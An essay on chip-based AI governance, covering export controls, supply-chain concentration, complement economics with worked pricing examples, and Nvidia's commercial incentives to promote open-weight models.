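# Compute suppliers' commercial incentives and the limits of chip-based AI governance

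## What is chip-based AI governance, and why does it depend on a few companies?

Chip-based AI governance attempts to influence who can build and run powerful artificial intelligence by controlling advanced chips, the machines that make them and the data centres that house them. The best-known measure is the export controls the United States placed on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. Researchers have proposed others, such as chip registers, reporting requirements for data centres and limits built into the hardware. All of these measures depend on a few companies that make money by selling chips, renting them out or supplying what goes into them.

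Chip-based AI governance works by controlling compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute matters because models have tended to improve fairly predictably as developers trained them with more of it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made what has become the standard case for governing AI through compute. They reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise in 13 years. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the rise came from developers spending more on chips.

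### Four properties of chips

A government could also try to control data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern because they can be detected, withheld and counted, and because their supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. In one of the paper's examples, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s (a leading AI chip of the time) draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling, storage and networking. The building that houses a large cluster needs permits and a power supply, and can cost up to several billion dollars. Outsiders can now estimate the capacity of such sites fairly well. A November 2026 estimate in *AI chips*, an ongoing data collection by the research group Epoch AI, put the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's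 largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But outsiders cannot see what the chips are being used for. The same building may train a new model, serve a chatbot and process payroll, and Sastry and colleagues concede that telling these uses apart would require the owner to monitor its machines and report on them.

Computing power is excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. To run a computation, a person must either own chips or rent time on someone else's, and the owner can cut the renter off. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict once published because anyone can copy them almost for free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

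Trained models are as easy to copy as other data. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. According to the paper's 2024 estimate, running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training it takes many thousands. A government that controls access to chips can therefore do a lot to limit who trains a frontier model, but much less to limit who uses it after its developer has released the weights.

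Chips are quantifiable in a way that research teams are not, so a legislator can write a number into a rule. An inspector can count chips, and every chip has a specification that lists its operations per second, its memory, and the speed at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these properties have limits. Some specialised models may be dangerous even though they need little compute, and developers who learned to spread one training run over many small sites would be harder to detect. The argument works best for very large models trained in very large data centres, which still account for most of what people worry about at the frontier.

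### The supply chain, stage by stage

Governments can use the other properties because the supply chain is concentrated, which leaves them few firms to watch as they follow the product. This concentration also gives companies their role in chip-based governance. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched some 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations involved in developing or deploying AI. Far fewer operate near the top of the chain, where the researchers look for chokepoints, stages where a few actors control the flow of something that everyone further down needs.

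Chipmaking depends on lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most advanced chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the EUV machines. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips without EUV, though Sastry and colleagues note that this would be significantly less efficient.

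ASML's customers include foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9% and 5.4%. These figures cover all chips, from car parts to AI processors. TSMC's share of advanced chips alone is probably higher; in 2020 it was about 90%.

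An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data quickly enough. Almost all high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips placed close to the processor, comes from three firms. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of revenue, and the American firm Micron took 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that analysts at Bernstein, using Korean export statistics, think Samsung passed SK hynix in the third quarter.

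The best-known firms are the chip designers, which mostly leave manufacturing to TSMC. Analysts compare their output in "H100-equivalents", which express each chip's peak speed as a number of Nvidia H100s. By that measure, Nvidia shipped about 65.5% of new AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google came second with roughly 22%, AMD and Amazon had about 5% each, and Huawei had 3%. Google's shipments have since doubled, to about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI also finds that the whole market doubles about every nine months, so Google's share may have hardly changed.

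Companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro install the chips in servers. People who write about chip policy often overlook this stage. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip vendor's customer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the chips. The vendor's sales records may therefore omit the data centre where the chips end up. This creates an opportunity for diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed.

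Most of the finished machines go to hyperscalers, the giant technology firms that run data centres around the world. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many AI developers rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of what they use, so a rule about who may train which models could be enforced through the companies they rent from. In the whole rental market, which includes ordinary computing as well as AI, Amazon had 26% in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

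The newest suppliers are the neoclouds, cloud firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with 2% of that rental market; Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* also names Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* put neocloud revenue at $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, about three times that of a year earlier, and forecast almost $180 billion for 2030. If that forecast is roughly right, regulators will have more rental firms to watch. Neoclouds also tend to offer "bare-metal" access, in which the customer gets the whole machine and runs its own software on it, so the provider probably knows less about what the customer is doing.

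### How an export control works

Governments have so far used these chokepoints mainly by requiring export licences, which give official permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. It issued its main controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The terms for China have changed since then, but the parts of the system are easiest to see in the 2023 version.

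An exporter first checks whether the chip's performance score is above the threshold at which BIS requires a licence. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold is 4,800, and an H100 scores about 16,000. Because a buyer could get round this limit by ordering more chips that are each weaker, BIS added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Under this test, a small chip can be controlled if its score is high enough for its size. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) summarises the change.

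Licensing also depends on where the chips are going and where the buyer is based. For China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. For a wider group of countries, it required a licence but presumed approval. A company headquartered in China lost the presumption of approval even when it wanted the chips for a data centre elsewhere.

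The exporter also has to check whether the buyer is on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for goods others might receive without one. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese entities to the list for their part in developing advanced chips.

These controls would achieve little if they covered only items made in the United States, because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule lets BIS also control items made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools, so BIS can forbid a Taiwanese foundry from making an advanced chip for a Chinese firm on the Entity List, even though no American company takes part in the sale.

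### Two aims that people often confuse

Export controls serve one aim, to deny compute to a rival state. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its rules by citing the danger that China would use advanced chips, partly through AI models, for weapons, military modernisation and surveillance. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. A separate estimate from customs records puts about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China, including chips made there. Neither estimate measures how much the controls contributed to China's small share.

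A different aim is to limit or verify dangerous AI development wherever it happens, including at home. Export licences don't help with domestic development, because a laboratory in California that rents chips in Texas exports nothing. This gap is large, as Epoch AI finds in the same customs-based work that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Sastry and colleagues describe measures that could fill it. Cloud firms could report large training runs, an international registry could record who holds which chips, and hardware could cap how many chips work together or block a risky run until several parties agree to it. The researchers offer these as options to explore, and they differ widely on which, if any, would be desirable.

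Much less exists in law. A 2024 summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence points to compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, under which only models trained with more than a set amount of compute face extra scrutiny. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European threshold is 10^25 operations, and a 2025 California law sets a higher one, 10^26. Both laws use compute to identify which models need scrutiny, but they place duties on the models' developers and none on Nvidia or TSMC.

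Governments that want to deny chips to a rival have a working licence system that binds suppliers. For restraining dangerous development, there are only a few thresholds, which bind developers, and a longer list of proposals. The difference matters considerably to suppliers, because export controls cost them sales in some foreign markets, while limits on development everywhere would apply to their biggest customers.

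### Who does the work

Companies do most of the work in a licence system. The seller classifies the chip, looks into the buyer and decides whether to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has several hundred employees to cover all controlled exports, and it cannot inspect each sale. In the 2023 rule, BIS gave exporters five new "red flags", warning signs that should make them examine a transaction more closely. These are useful, but they work only if the exporter wants to investigate.

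Officials also depend on the firms for knowledge. One commenter on the 2022 rules estimated that they affected tens of millions of items, each of which somebody would have to analyse or mark. Another told BIS that the government did not fully understand many aspects of commercial supply chains and technology. Industry has an interest in saying so, and BIS did not always give way. When commenters asked for more time, it answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Still, BIS revised its chip thresholds after what it called extensive engagement with its technical advisory committees, one of its main channels to industry.

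More money could fix a government's shortage of staff, but technical access is harder to get. A cloud firm can see who rents its chips and at least some of how they use them, a server maker knows where it sent the machines, and a chip designer controls the firmware, the low-level software that could let a chip report its location or refuse to run a job. A government has none of this access unless the companies provide it or the law compels them to. Controls on compute therefore depend heavily on companies that all earn more when more buyers use more chips, which raises the question of how well those controls can work.

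## Why would a chip seller want AI models to be cheap and widely available?

Anyone who wants to use AI needs both a model and the chips to run it, and usually has one budget for the two. If the model gets cheaper, more people can afford both, so the chip seller can sell more chips or charge more for each. Economists call such products complements. This reasoning fits AI less well when chips are scarce, or when cheap models leave nobody with a reason to train new ones.

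### The theory of complements

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the theory in his 1838 book, *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. He imagined that one monopolist sold all the copper and another all the zinc, and that both metals were used only to make brass. Each seller chose the price that maximised his own profit. Cournot proved that brass would then cost more than if a single firm owned both metals. When the copper seller raises his price, people buy less brass, so the zinc seller loses sales too, but the copper seller has no reason to care about that loss. A merged firm would bear all of it, so it would charge less, earn more than the two sellers combined and leave buyers better off. Competition lawyers still use the result. *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* (Salinger, 2008) quotes European merger guidelines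 that refer to a "Cournot effect".

The copper and zinc sellers each sell directly to the same buyer, but AI firms usually form a chain. A laboratory rents chips, runs its model on them and sells the finished service. When the firms in a chain are monopolists, each adds its own margin on top of the one before, a problem textbooks call double marginalisation. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits the economist Joseph Spengler with showing in 1950 that successive monopolists produce less and charge more than one integrated firm.

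A firm can escape the problem by buying the maker of its complement. The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky described a cheaper way in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), a blog post that is still the technology industry's usual reference on the subject: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Commoditising a product means making it interchangeable and cheap, so that its sellers earn little beyond their costs. A company that does this to its complement while keeping its own product scarce collects much of what customers save.

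Spolsky used the rule to explain why IBM spent millions on free software, including the Linux operating system. IBM was becoming a consulting company, and a customer who pays nothing for software has more to spend on consultants. The writer Gwern, who collects dozens of cases in *Laws of Tech*, explains Google's free projects in much the same way. Google earns its money from advertising, so it gains when more people browse the web on their phones. Phone makers can install its Android operating system without paying for a licence, which helps keep phones cheap.

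The strategy can also hurt the firm that tries it. IBM published the technical details of its personal computer so that other companies would make cheap add-ons, and they did. But competitors also cloned the machine, and Microsoft had kept the right to sell them its operating system, so the computer became a commodity and Microsoft took the profit.

Spolsky concluded from such cases that software firms could easily commoditise hardware but hardware firms would struggle to commoditise software, because people dislike changing programs. That counts against chip sellers, but Rickard argued in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* (2021) that the cloud had reversed the pattern. AI models do seem easier to swap than office software. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a study in which closed models, whose weights the developer keeps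 private, handled about 80% of the text on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had a 23% share. The two figures measure slightly different things, and OpenRouter attracts developers who switch easily, so the market as a whole has probably moved less.

The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the market for AI models. Akimitsu measures concentration at each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine firms of equal size. The advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory scores 8,100, equivalent to little more than one firm.

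### A worked example

Suppose each unit of AI use takes one unit of chips and one unit of model, and neither costs anything to produce. Call the chip price Pc and the model price Pm. The number of units people buy is

Q = 100 − (Pc + Pm).

If both sellers are monopolists, the chip seller's profit is Pc × (100 − Pc − Pm). For any given model price, the chip seller earns the most by charging (100 − Pm) / 2. Likewise, the model seller earns the most by charging (100 − Pc) / 2. Both conditions hold only when each seller charges 33.3. Users then pay 66.7 for the pair and buy 33.3 units, and each seller earns 1,111.

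Now suppose many firms offer equally good models, so competition drives the model price to zero. The chip seller raises its price to 50. Users still pay less per unit than before, and they buy 50 units. The chip seller earns 2,500, the most a single monopolist selling both products could make, without having to buy a model developer.

The conclusion is the same in the chain version, but the gap is larger. If the chip monopolist sets its price first and a model monopolist then adds a margin, the chip price is 50 and the final price is 75. People buy only 25 units, and the chip seller earns 1,250. Competition among model makers again doubles the chip seller's profit, to 2,500.

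Even a partial fall in model prices helps the chip seller, which charges 45 and earns 2,025 when the model price is 10. A chip seller might therefore dislike rules that bind only its customers. If models were free and a safety requirement then added 10 to the cost of every unit of model use, the chip seller would lose 475, or 19% of its profit, even though the requirement didn't apply to it. Cournot found a similar effect for two ingredients that competing producers sell, where the price of one falls when the other becomes more expensive to make.

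| Case | Model price | Chip price | Units sold | Chip seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monopolists | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 |
| Model makers compete but keep a small margin | 10 | 45 | 45 | 2,025 |
| Free models | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Free models, chip supply fixed at 33.3 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |

### When chips are scarce

The last row changes one assumption by capping chip production at 33.3 units, whatever the price. When models become free, the chip seller would like to sell 50 units but can't, so it raises its price to 66.7, where demand matches supply. Its profit doubles from 1,111 to 2,222 because it now receives all the profit the model maker used to earn. Users pay the same as before and get the same amount of AI.

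In a shortage, cheap models enrich chip sellers without spreading compute. Free weights may still change who runs a model, and they remove the developer's control over what people do with it. But the number of copies that can run at once depends on the supply of chips. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI ran into this limit in July 2026. Its model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights, but within days, Taboga reports, it had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of capacity.

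If supply is tighter still, the theory no longer determines how two monopolists would divide the money. With only 25 units of chips, a chip and model together sell for 75, and any chip price between 25 and 50 is stable if the model price makes up the rest. The chip seller could earn anything from 625 to 1,250, or 1,875 if models were free. Cournot noticed this gap in his theory and thought it would vanish in real markets. With AI, the split probably depends on bargaining over long contracts, which gives a chip seller another reason to prefer weak model makers.

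A shortage also gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories. As supply grows, the chip price falls back towards 50 and the extra use appears after all. Cheap models may therefore have a small effect on the spread of AI this year but a large one a few years later.

### Cheap because of competition, or cheap because of efficiency

A model may be cheap because its seller earns a thin margin, which is the case complement theory covers. It may also be cheap because it needs less computation for each answer, which can reduce demand for chips.

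In the example with free models and a chip price of 50, a unit of use would cost 25 if engineers halved the chips it needs and the chip price stayed the same. People would buy 75 units of use instead of 50, but these would need only 37.5 units of chips, so chip sales would fall by a quarter. A monopolist could avoid the loss by doubling the price of each chip, though few sellers could count on being able to do that. If the price can't rise, chip sales exceed their original level only if halving the cost of use more than doubles the amount of use. That outcome is called the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that coal burning rose as engines became more efficient.

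DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for OpenAI's comparable o1-preview. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.) Anyone could host R1, so its price could not stay far above the cost of renting chips. DeepSeek also reported that training had taken very little compute. Investors focused more on this than on the price, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January.

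Moonshot charged about half as much per token for Kimi K3 as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used an unusually large number of tokens, so running the same set of tests cost only 29% less. Moonshot did not claim a breakthrough in efficiency. In the days around K3's release, Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, while those of two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga interprets this as a response to news of one more competitor among model makers. That roughly fits complement theory, except that a pure chip seller should have gained. Investors were already repricing chip stocks, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again, so these falls don't isolate the effect of the model's release.

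The longer record looks better for chip sellers. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, and it may be. But models also became much more useful over those 18 months, and newer methods use more tokens for each task, so the growth can't all be due to lower prices.

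Direct estimates of how much demand responds to price differ. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that a 1% fall in price raises use by 1.42%, but this figure comes from a simulation. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds that overall demand responds little to price, although use of some very cheap models rose sharply. If most users are that insensitive to price, cheaper models would still let chip sellers charge more but would increase AI use only slightly.

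### What formal models of AI add

Economists have begun to build formal models of the AI supply chain, but the main ones don't include a chip seller. They start one stage later, with the firm that sells access to an AI model.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market with one AI model provider and two competing firms that adapt its model for their own customers. Compute appears only as a cost to the provider. As that cost falls, the provider earns more and consumers gain, while the two downstream firms may lose. Qian and colleagues also find that compute subsidies help consumers only when compute and data preparation are already cheap. Adding a chip monopolist to the model might change that finding, because the monopolist could raise its price and keep part of the subsidy, and would keep all of it in the shortage example above.

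*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows fees adjusting in this way between a different pair of firms, though its economic model again includes no compute seller. An established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its AI model, a second company adapts the AI model for users, and a rival developer arrives later. When use of the AI model is subsidised, the established developer sometimes raises its fee by more than the subsidy. A law requiring full openness can also lead to a higher fee, because the developer had kept its fee low to win a lasting customer and raises it once openness makes it too easy for that customer to leave. Openness therefore doesn't always bring the low prices that a chip seller gains from.

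*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) examines a single firm's decision whether to publish its model. The larger the firm's lead in quality over existing open models, the more it gains by keeping its model closed. Free models would then tend to come from firms that are behind or only slightly ahead, and the best model at any time would usually be sold above cost.

A firm might also want to keep a product from some buyers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) assumes a single upstream provider of model access and studies how it could disadvantage downstream rivals by means other than price. That assumption is reasonable for customers who have built their products around a particular model, but much less so for those who can switch. By the same reasoning, a chip seller that owned part of one laboratory would have a reason to favour that laboratory over others. ProMarket raises this concern about Nvidia's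 investments in model makers.

These papers are useful on fees, openness and subsidies, but the claim that a chip seller gains from cheap AI models still rests on Cournot's general theory and on examples like the one above. Testing it properly for AI would require an economic model that includes a chip seller with market power, limited factory capacity and laboratories that decide how much to train.

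### Where the theory can fail

The most serious gap is that the worked example assumes the model already exists. Someone has to pay to train the next one, and much of that money goes on chips. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) sets out the usual reasoning: a better model satisfies more potential customers, so its owner can charge more per token, which justifies the training. If an equally good model is free, the owner can't charge the higher price and has little reason to pay for the training.

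Very large sums depend on AI companies' future profits. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined annual revenue of between $733 billion and $2.79 trillion in ten years' time to justify their valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion, depending on the financial assumptions. Anthropic alone has committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay about 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. In 2025 it lost more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, so its investors were paying for compute that its revenue did not cover.

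In the worked example, suppose free models bring in no money for training, while a monopoly model maker spends all of the 1,111 it earns on training chips. The chip seller earns 2,222 from users and the model maker together, less than the 2,500 it would earn with free models. But if investors add more than 278 to the model maker's spending on chips, the chip seller earns more with the monopolist. Anthropic's losses in 2025 were much larger than that relative to its revenue, though not all of the money went on compute.

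In one small example, companies renting out chips did well from Stability AI's free image-generation models for as long as Stability's investors were paying for them. According to Gwern, Stability paid to develop popular models and gave them away. Cheap cloud hosts and specialised competitors made money from the models, while few people wanted Stability's own paid services. When the investors' money ran out, the chief executive lost his job and the company did not release its last model of 2024.

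Something similar could happen on a much larger scale. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that the Western data-centre boom depends on confidence, so disappointing demand would lead investors to cut back just as competition became fiercest. Chips also last for years, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that Nvidia has to price each new generation against the older chips its customers already own. If larger models stopped appearing, those customers would have less reason to replace their chips.

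However, cheap models needn't ruin the laboratories that make them. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* argues that laboratories are most likely to find lasting profits in products and services built around their models. Those profits would continue to fund training. But a chip seller's gain from cheap models depends on what users pay for everything besides chips. If the laboratory gives away the model and charges 33.3 for the software around it, the chip seller's position is the same as in the first row of the table.

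A chip seller may also earn more from a few rich buyers than from many poor ones. *State of AI* describes businesses with critical tasks paying high prices for the best models, while hobbyists look for cheap ones. For example, a chip seller would earn 2,700 by selling 30 units at 90 to one laboratory, but 2,500 by selling 50 units at 50 to people running free models. A handful of American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so chip sellers have to consider more than the widest possible market.

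Large buyers can also design their own chips, but smaller ones rarely can. If a buyer could make an equivalent chip for 20, the seller in the example with free models could charge no more than 20. It would sell 80 units and earn 1,600 instead of 2,500, and users would keep most of the benefit of free models. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) treats the chips that Google and Amazon design as early signs that buyers are moving away from Nvidia, but cep's *Competition in GenAI* finds that Nvidia's dominance has grown despite Google's chips. Both may be right, because Google has become the second-largest supplier of AI compute but remains far behind Nvidia.

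The simple theory also doesn't cover Google, which designs chips, owns data centres and trains models. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the largest AI firms are increasingly spreading across the supply chain. A firm that owns both the chips and the models already earns the combined profit. It may want rivals' models to be cheap when it rents chips to their users, but expensive when those models compete with its own.

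### Many model makers or free models?

These objections suggest that a chip seller usually does best with several competing customers, each with enough money to train its own models. Competition keeps the model makers' margins low, as free models would, but each of them still buys chips for training. If everyone used one free model, the seller would supply chips for training only that model.

The small-margin row of the table roughly illustrates the trade-off. Model makers that charge 10 take in a total of 450, and the chip seller earns 2,025 from users. If the model makers spend all their revenue on training chips, the chip seller earns 2,475 in total, 25 less than the 2,500 it would earn with free models. A small margin is therefore better for the chip seller than no margin if it attracts more than 25 from investors. Better models may also increase what users are willing to pay.

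Anthropic's results in 2026 looked a bit like this. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of about $559 million, a margin of roughly 5%. Investors still valued it at close to a trillion dollars. A company like this is an excellent customer for a chip seller, as long as its investors continue to accept low profits.

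Having several customers also protects the chip seller in negotiations. Gwern compares the seller to an arms dealer who sells to all sides. A single customer can demand a low price, and two can cooperate, so the seller is much better off with three or more. The seller's position is stronger still if none of them is large enough to design a good chip of its own.

Free models are more attractive to a chip seller when someone else pays to train them, such as a government, a company funded by advertising, or a laboratory trying to catch up. Free models also reach users who would never buy from a leading laboratory, and they limit how much those laboratories can raise prices. A chip seller can also publish its own models, as Nvidia does. An analyst told The Daily Upside that this leaves Nvidia's customers with more money for hardware.

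A chip seller's preference for many competing model developers is probably a bigger problem for chip-based governance than its preference for free models. If a rule limited frontier training to a few licensed laboratories, the seller would have fewer customers, each with more bargaining power, and those laboratories could charge users more because they faced less competition. The seller would therefore have a reason to resist the rule even if it applied only to model developers.

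## Does the chip makers' conduct fit that theory?

Nvidia's conduct mostly fits the theory that a chip seller gains from cheap AI models. The company tells investors that open models help it sell chips, pays to develop such models, and campaigns against restricting them. But it has invested far more in other companies, including two laboratories that sell closed models. It seems to care more about having many customers than about making every model free.

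### What Nvidia tells its investors

Public companies in the US have to disclose the main risks to their business. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed in May, Nvidia said that demand for open-source models promotes the use of its products. It also listed limits on its ability to support Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen as a business risk. Nvidia first gave this warning in May 2025, four months after investors had treated DeepSeek's R1 model as a threat to chip sales. The company was instead warning them about the risk of being unable to support such models.

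The lawyers who draft these disclosures would rather list too many risks than too few, because shareholders can sue over an omission. The warning therefore doesn't show how much Nvidia thinks it would lose. It is still good evidence that Nvidia sees open models as a source of demand, since the company had little reason to invent the connection. Its next update, the report for the quarter to October, was late, and on 1 December its finance chief, Colette Kress, said only that it was nearly complete, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

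Nvidia (2026) said more when it announced its results for the quarter to July. It told investors that a single laboratory had been driving the construction of AI data centres a year earlier, but that there was now "a golden age of new AI labs and startups", with several frontier laboratories growing at once and a thriving set of open models. The theory predicts that a chip seller would want something very close to this, with several well-funded customers competing with one another and free models for everybody else.

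Nvidia has reason to seek more demand even during a shortage, because it has to order parts and factory capacity long before it sells the finished product. Kress said in December that customers still wanted more than the company could supply, and in a shortage cheap models can raise the price of chips but not the number sold. But Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. A firm that has promised to buy that much needs to be confident that demand will last, and open models are one way to spread demand beyond a handful of laboratories.

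### What Nvidia pays for open models

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. It has its own family of models, Nemotron, and in March 2026 it launched the Nemotron Coalition to bring other AI companies into the work.

The plan averages $5.2 billion a year, about a fifth of Nvidia's annual rate of research and development spending in the spring of 2026. The sum is modest for Nvidia, though from most companies it would be an enormous gift to the public. In the quarter to October, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so it keeps about 75 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying for the goods. The open models would pay for themselves if they added roughly $7 billion a year to sales, which is 1.5% of annual revenue at that quarter's rate.

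The theory suggested that free models benefit a chip seller most when someone else pays to train them. Nvidia is paying to train some itself, but its market share makes this less surprising. A free model raises demand for every seller's chips, and Nvidia, as the market leader, can expect much of the benefit. AMD would gain much less from the same spending.

In September 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open models, for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of around $150 million. Nvidia would need decades to recover its money from a business of that size, but it could do so from about $17 billion of extra chip sales, which is two weeks of Nvidia's revenue.

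Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave different reasons in the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). He wrote that open models let companies, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch, and that they would help AI to advance safely and strengthen cybersecurity. He concluded that "AI advances faster when people can build together." He didn't mention chip sales, so Nvidia gives one explanation to developers and another to shareholders. That isn't necessarily insincere, because wider access to AI and higher chip sales largely go together.

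Huang promised that users of Hugging Face would not need Nvidia chips and that the site would keep supporting rival hardware. He also said that Nvidia was already the site's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. More than 18 million people use the site. Nvidia will earn from the purchase only by enlarging the whole market if it keeps the promise, but if rival chips gradually work less well on the site, it will have bought a way to steer developers towards its own.

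### The open-weights letter

By then Nvidia had already made the case for open models to American policymakers. Huang says he co-wrote an open letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. The signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation, in which a developer uses one model's outputs to train another. They accept that some copying of closed models is unlawful, but want targeted remedies rather than a sweeping restriction on the technique.

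All of this would help a company that sells chips. Public money for start-ups' compute would buy chips directly. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up with a leading laboratory, so a ban would tend to keep models expensive. The signatories also make the previous section's economic argument from the buyer's side, saying that open weights let an organisation build on advanced models without "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They make no request about chip exports.

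On safety, the signatories concede that a developer who publishes a model's weights loses control of them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that a world with only a few closed models would have single points of failure. The argument is reasonable for software, where defenders who find a flaw can often fix it quickly. It is weaker for dangers such as engineered diseases, where defenders may need years to respond.

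More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which joined after the first signatories. Anthropic had not signed. The final list includes Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which together shipped about 97% of new AI compute at the end of 2025. Intel also signed, as did the server makers Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo and the neoclouds CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Oracle did not sign.

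There is much less support higher up the supply chain. ASML, TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory did not sign, although they too sell more when people run more AI. Their absence is only weak evidence against the theory, because they may not have been interested in an argument about American policy on models. Most of them are also foreign, though foreign companies such as Siemens, SAP and Nokia did sign. Their absence does suggest that the campaign comes from the firms closest to the people who run models.

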